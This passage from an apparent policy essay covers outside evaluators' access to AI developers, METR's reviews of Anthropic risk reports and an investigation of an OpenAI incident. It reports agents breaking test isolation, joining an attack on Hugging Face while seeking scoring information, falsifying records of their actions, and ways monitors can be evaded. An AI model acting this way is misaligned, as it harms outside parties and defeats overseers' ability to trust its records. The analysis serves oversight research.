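The first five rows could form the core, which would fix the definitions and how organisations report uncertainty. Sector regulators or the organisations themselves would set the thresholds, because a hospital may need to catch nearly every missed bleed, while a shop can tolerate some poor product descriptions. Detection rates also wouldn't be comparable across settings. If a hospital catches 95% of errors planted in scans and a developer catches 95% of staged sabotage, their oversight isn't necessarily equally good.

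The core would also have to cover what vendors and deployers tell each other. A vendor should state which version it tested, what its monitors could see and when it changes the model, since an update may invalidate a hospital's own results. The hospital should report errors that its reviewers missed, with patients' details removed. If 20 hospitals each miss one error of the same kind, none is likely to recognise a pattern, but the vendor could.

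## How much evaluators must see and be free to publish

Evaluators need evidence that only the company holds in order to report coverage, detection and response under a common core. Most developers now promise outsiders "access", but that could mean a week of querying a model or a desk next to the company's safety team. People disagree about how much access evaluators need and how much they should be free to publish.

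### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions. The scheme is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, but most of it also works for evaluating oversight.

The first dimension is access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the evaluator see everything the model computes.

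Evaluators also need information about the training data, how the company has set up the model for use, the company's own test results and its safeguards. They need enough time as well. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Having one kind of access only partly makes up for lacking another. For example, an evaluator with only five days can't do much with a thousand pages of internal test reports.

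Each kind of access also carries risks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct its weights. Leaked details of safeguards would help attackers. Longer evaluations take staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do. Evaluators need good security too, and METR (2026) considered both of its security incidents that year to be near misses.

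### What each access level shows about oversight

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels. These describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels grade how much confidence an audit can support. The last column below extends the access levels to oversight, which the original scheme does not cover.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Main security cost | What it could show about oversight |
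|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards; a description of the safeguards and their measured performance; at least 20 business days | Low, though a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards | Whether the model's reasoning is readable and whether safeguards stop fairly obvious attacks |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, the safeguards' response to each input, and details of the company's test methods | Clues to the model's design; records of successful attacks | How narrowly safeguards caught each attack, and how they cope with a model trained to evade them |
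| AL3 | Also full access to internals, complete internal test reports and alert thresholds; more than 20 business days | Enough detail to copy parts of the model or plan around its safeguards | Whether the model recognises tests without saying so, and whether the company's detection figures match its records |

Suppose a monitor scores each run from 0 to 100 and flags anything at 70 or above. An evaluator stages 40 attacks, and the monitor flags them all. At AL1, the evaluator sees only the flags and reports a perfect result. At AL2, the evaluator also sees the scores, and 15 of the attacks scored between 70 and 73. A slightly better attacker might get all 15 past the monitor.

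Access to token probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model starts an attack in one of every 10,000 runs, an evaluator with black-box access needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can see how likely the model is to write a particular command in a given situation, though this measurement would miss attacks that start with a different command.

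Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum the EU's Code requires and that companies could offer AL2 now. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Even AL3 leaves out much of what an evaluator of oversight needs. It includes the company's rules on which employees may use its systems, but not the logs of internal agents, the alert queue or the records of how staff responded. An evaluator with complete access to a model could therefore still be unable to tell whether anyone was monitoring it.

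A standard for oversight would need a fourth dimension, access to the organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a similar reason for placing evaluators inside companies: many risks depend on whether monitors cover all deployments and how the company reacts to worrying behaviour.

### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the US think tank Brookings, is about how to make the access that companies have promised produce useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters for oversight because a company can advertise an evaluator's access before the evaluator has found anything out.

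Evaluators give readers evidence when they write, "We drew 200 severe alerts at random from March to June, and staff had answered 170 of them within 30 minutes." A reader can calculate the rate, 85%, and ask whether the sample was fair. If evaluators write only "We had full access to the company's alert queue," they describe their access but give readers no results to check.

An evaluator should therefore publish the items in the earlier model statement, as well as which records it examined, who selected them and which facts came only from the company.

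### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed arguments from two Anthropic risk reports and agreed with both conclusions, but found that only the first report contained enough evidence for its conclusion. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's February argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

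| | October 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic shared | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and written and spoken answers | An internal review, the questions in a staff survey, and some results from monitoring for faster research |
| What stayed private | Small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research; answers to METR's checklist | Much of the evidence behind the report, though METR had no specific redactions to assess |
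| What changed | Anthropic corrected a statement about training and addressed many of METR's objections | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |
| What METR took on trust | Estimates of the computing power behind each model, and most checklist answers | Follow-up conversations with staff, which METR saw only in summary |

In both cases, METR's follow-up questions uncovered an important mistake.

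In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters for oversight because it can teach a model to leave out what a monitor looks for.

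The 2026 mistake concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review.

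A more basic flaw was that the survey's lowest answer was "less than 50%", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box. Access to all the responses would not have solved this, because the survey never collected the information. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%".

METR agreed with the 2026 conclusion largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) likewise said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. A model that only employees use has no such public record, so evaluators need more evidence from the company to be equally confident.

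METR tried to verify the 2025 checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, though a single interview can't confirm much about a whole company.

METR had also asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, and the company shared some evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of misbehaving agents, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. That was probably a sensible technical decision, but it left readers without an independent detection rate.

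The later reviews were better at showing what had changed. In 2025, METR disclosed that its list of significant issues had shrunk from six to three between drafts, but readers couldn't compare the lists. In 2026, it published both an original review and an updated one that accounted for expected corrections. A standard should require both versions whenever a company revises its claims during a review. Otherwise, the public sees only the corrected argument and may think the company got it right the first time.

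### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would score them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to investigate. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, mostly about which models took part and how they reasoned, cooperated and concealed their actions. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

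METR's own view of what a full investigation needs, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it, is a useful comparison:

| Access METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most with small gaps |
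| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

Access improved during the investigation. The first visit lasted two days, and the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. They then drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

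This check is a good model for other evaluators. If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, their report would have relied only on transcripts the company had chosen, which were about a fifth of those they eventually saw.

The logs were not fully reliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, though only in small experiments. Evaluators of oversight should compare agents' transcripts with a separate record that the agents can't alter, such as network logs on a protected server.

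The investigators also had too much to read, so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Wider access is less useful if evaluators don't have time to check what their tools find.

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August. The investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37 (Fortune, 2026). The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

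The main limitation for oversight was scope, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which they didn't see before it came out, states that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident. The public therefore got 91 pages of independent evidence about what the agents did, but only OpenAI's claim that its normal oversight would have caught them.

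The investigators also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Checking Anthropic's own search

Anthropic searched internally for similar incidents and found four. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four tests involved.

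An evaluator could check such a search, but a random sample would be a poor way to do it. Anthropic's first scan left about 470 million transcripts unflagged. If an evaluator read 3,000 of these and found no incidents, as many as 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 470,000, could still contain one.

The evaluator could do better by hiding 50 realistic records of escaped agents among the transcripts and running the same search. If the search found all 50, its miss rate for cases like those would probably be below 6%. The evaluator could publish that figure without revealing any customer's conversation.

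Researchers could rerun Mythos 5 in simulations after the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, but investigators at OpenAI had to infer the main model's motives from what it had written.

### Public methods and private test cases

If an evaluator publishes its test cases, other people can find mistakes in them and repeat the test. But published cases soon lose their value. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that models can learn the questions and answers during training, and that even when they don't, developers often aim for good results on known tests. Publishing a set of attacks on a monitor also shows attackers which tricks to avoid.

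The evaluator can publish the method and some of the test cases. Suppose it writes 300 attacks, randomly chooses 200 to publish and keeps 100 private. At first, a company's monitor catches 88% of each group. A year later it catches 98% of the public attacks but still 88% of the private ones. Because the evaluator split the attacks at random, the private ones are unlikely to be much harder. The company has probably tuned its monitor to the public attacks, so 88% is the better estimate of how many new attacks of this kind it would catch.

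Private cases also become less useful over time. A monitor has to read an attack to judge it, so the attack may end up in the company's logs. The EU's Code bars signatories from training models on evaluators' work without consent, and a standard for oversight should apply the same rule to tuning monitors. Evaluators could also replace some private cases after each round and publish the old ones, except for any that would still help an attacker. Outsiders could then check past results after a delay.

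A second evaluator should examine the private cases in the meantime. Otherwise nobody outside the first evaluator could tell whether a low score came from a weak monitor or from badly labelled attacks.

### Redactions that expire

Some information needs protection for only a few weeks, while some should probably never become public. The limits below are illustrations:

| Reason for secrecy | Possible rule |
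|---|---|
| An unfixed flaw in a monitor | Publish details after the fix; after 90 days, disclose that a serious flaw is still open |
| Training methods or use of computing power | Publish after 12 months unless the company gives a specific reason for an extension |
| Customers' personal data | Keep private, but publish totals |
| Instructions that could help someone cause mass harm | Keep private, but let a second qualified evaluator read them |

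A time limit also gives the company a reason to fix a monitor quickly. Without a limit, the company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

Time limits do little for readers who need the result now. A statement about whether redactions affected the conclusions helps them more and takes almost no effort to write. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. The report on the OpenAI incident has a similar statement. Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that they had made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, a kind of influence that a list of redactions would not show.

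But such a statement covers only what the evaluator agreed to examine. At OpenAI, it could be accurate even if the company's claim about its guardrails went unchecked. The statement should therefore appear next to a description of the evaluation's scope that lists any important questions the company refused to allow. The AI Evaluator Forum already asks for most of this in its open letter.

Readers also have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what was important. In October 2025, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions to the company's own report. It considered their extent, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked where they were.

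A second evaluator could do the same when a company redacts an outsider's report. If another evaluator had been allowed to read the full version of METR's heavily redacted November assessment, it could have told the public whether the hidden evidence supported METR's estimate, without revealing any of that evidence.
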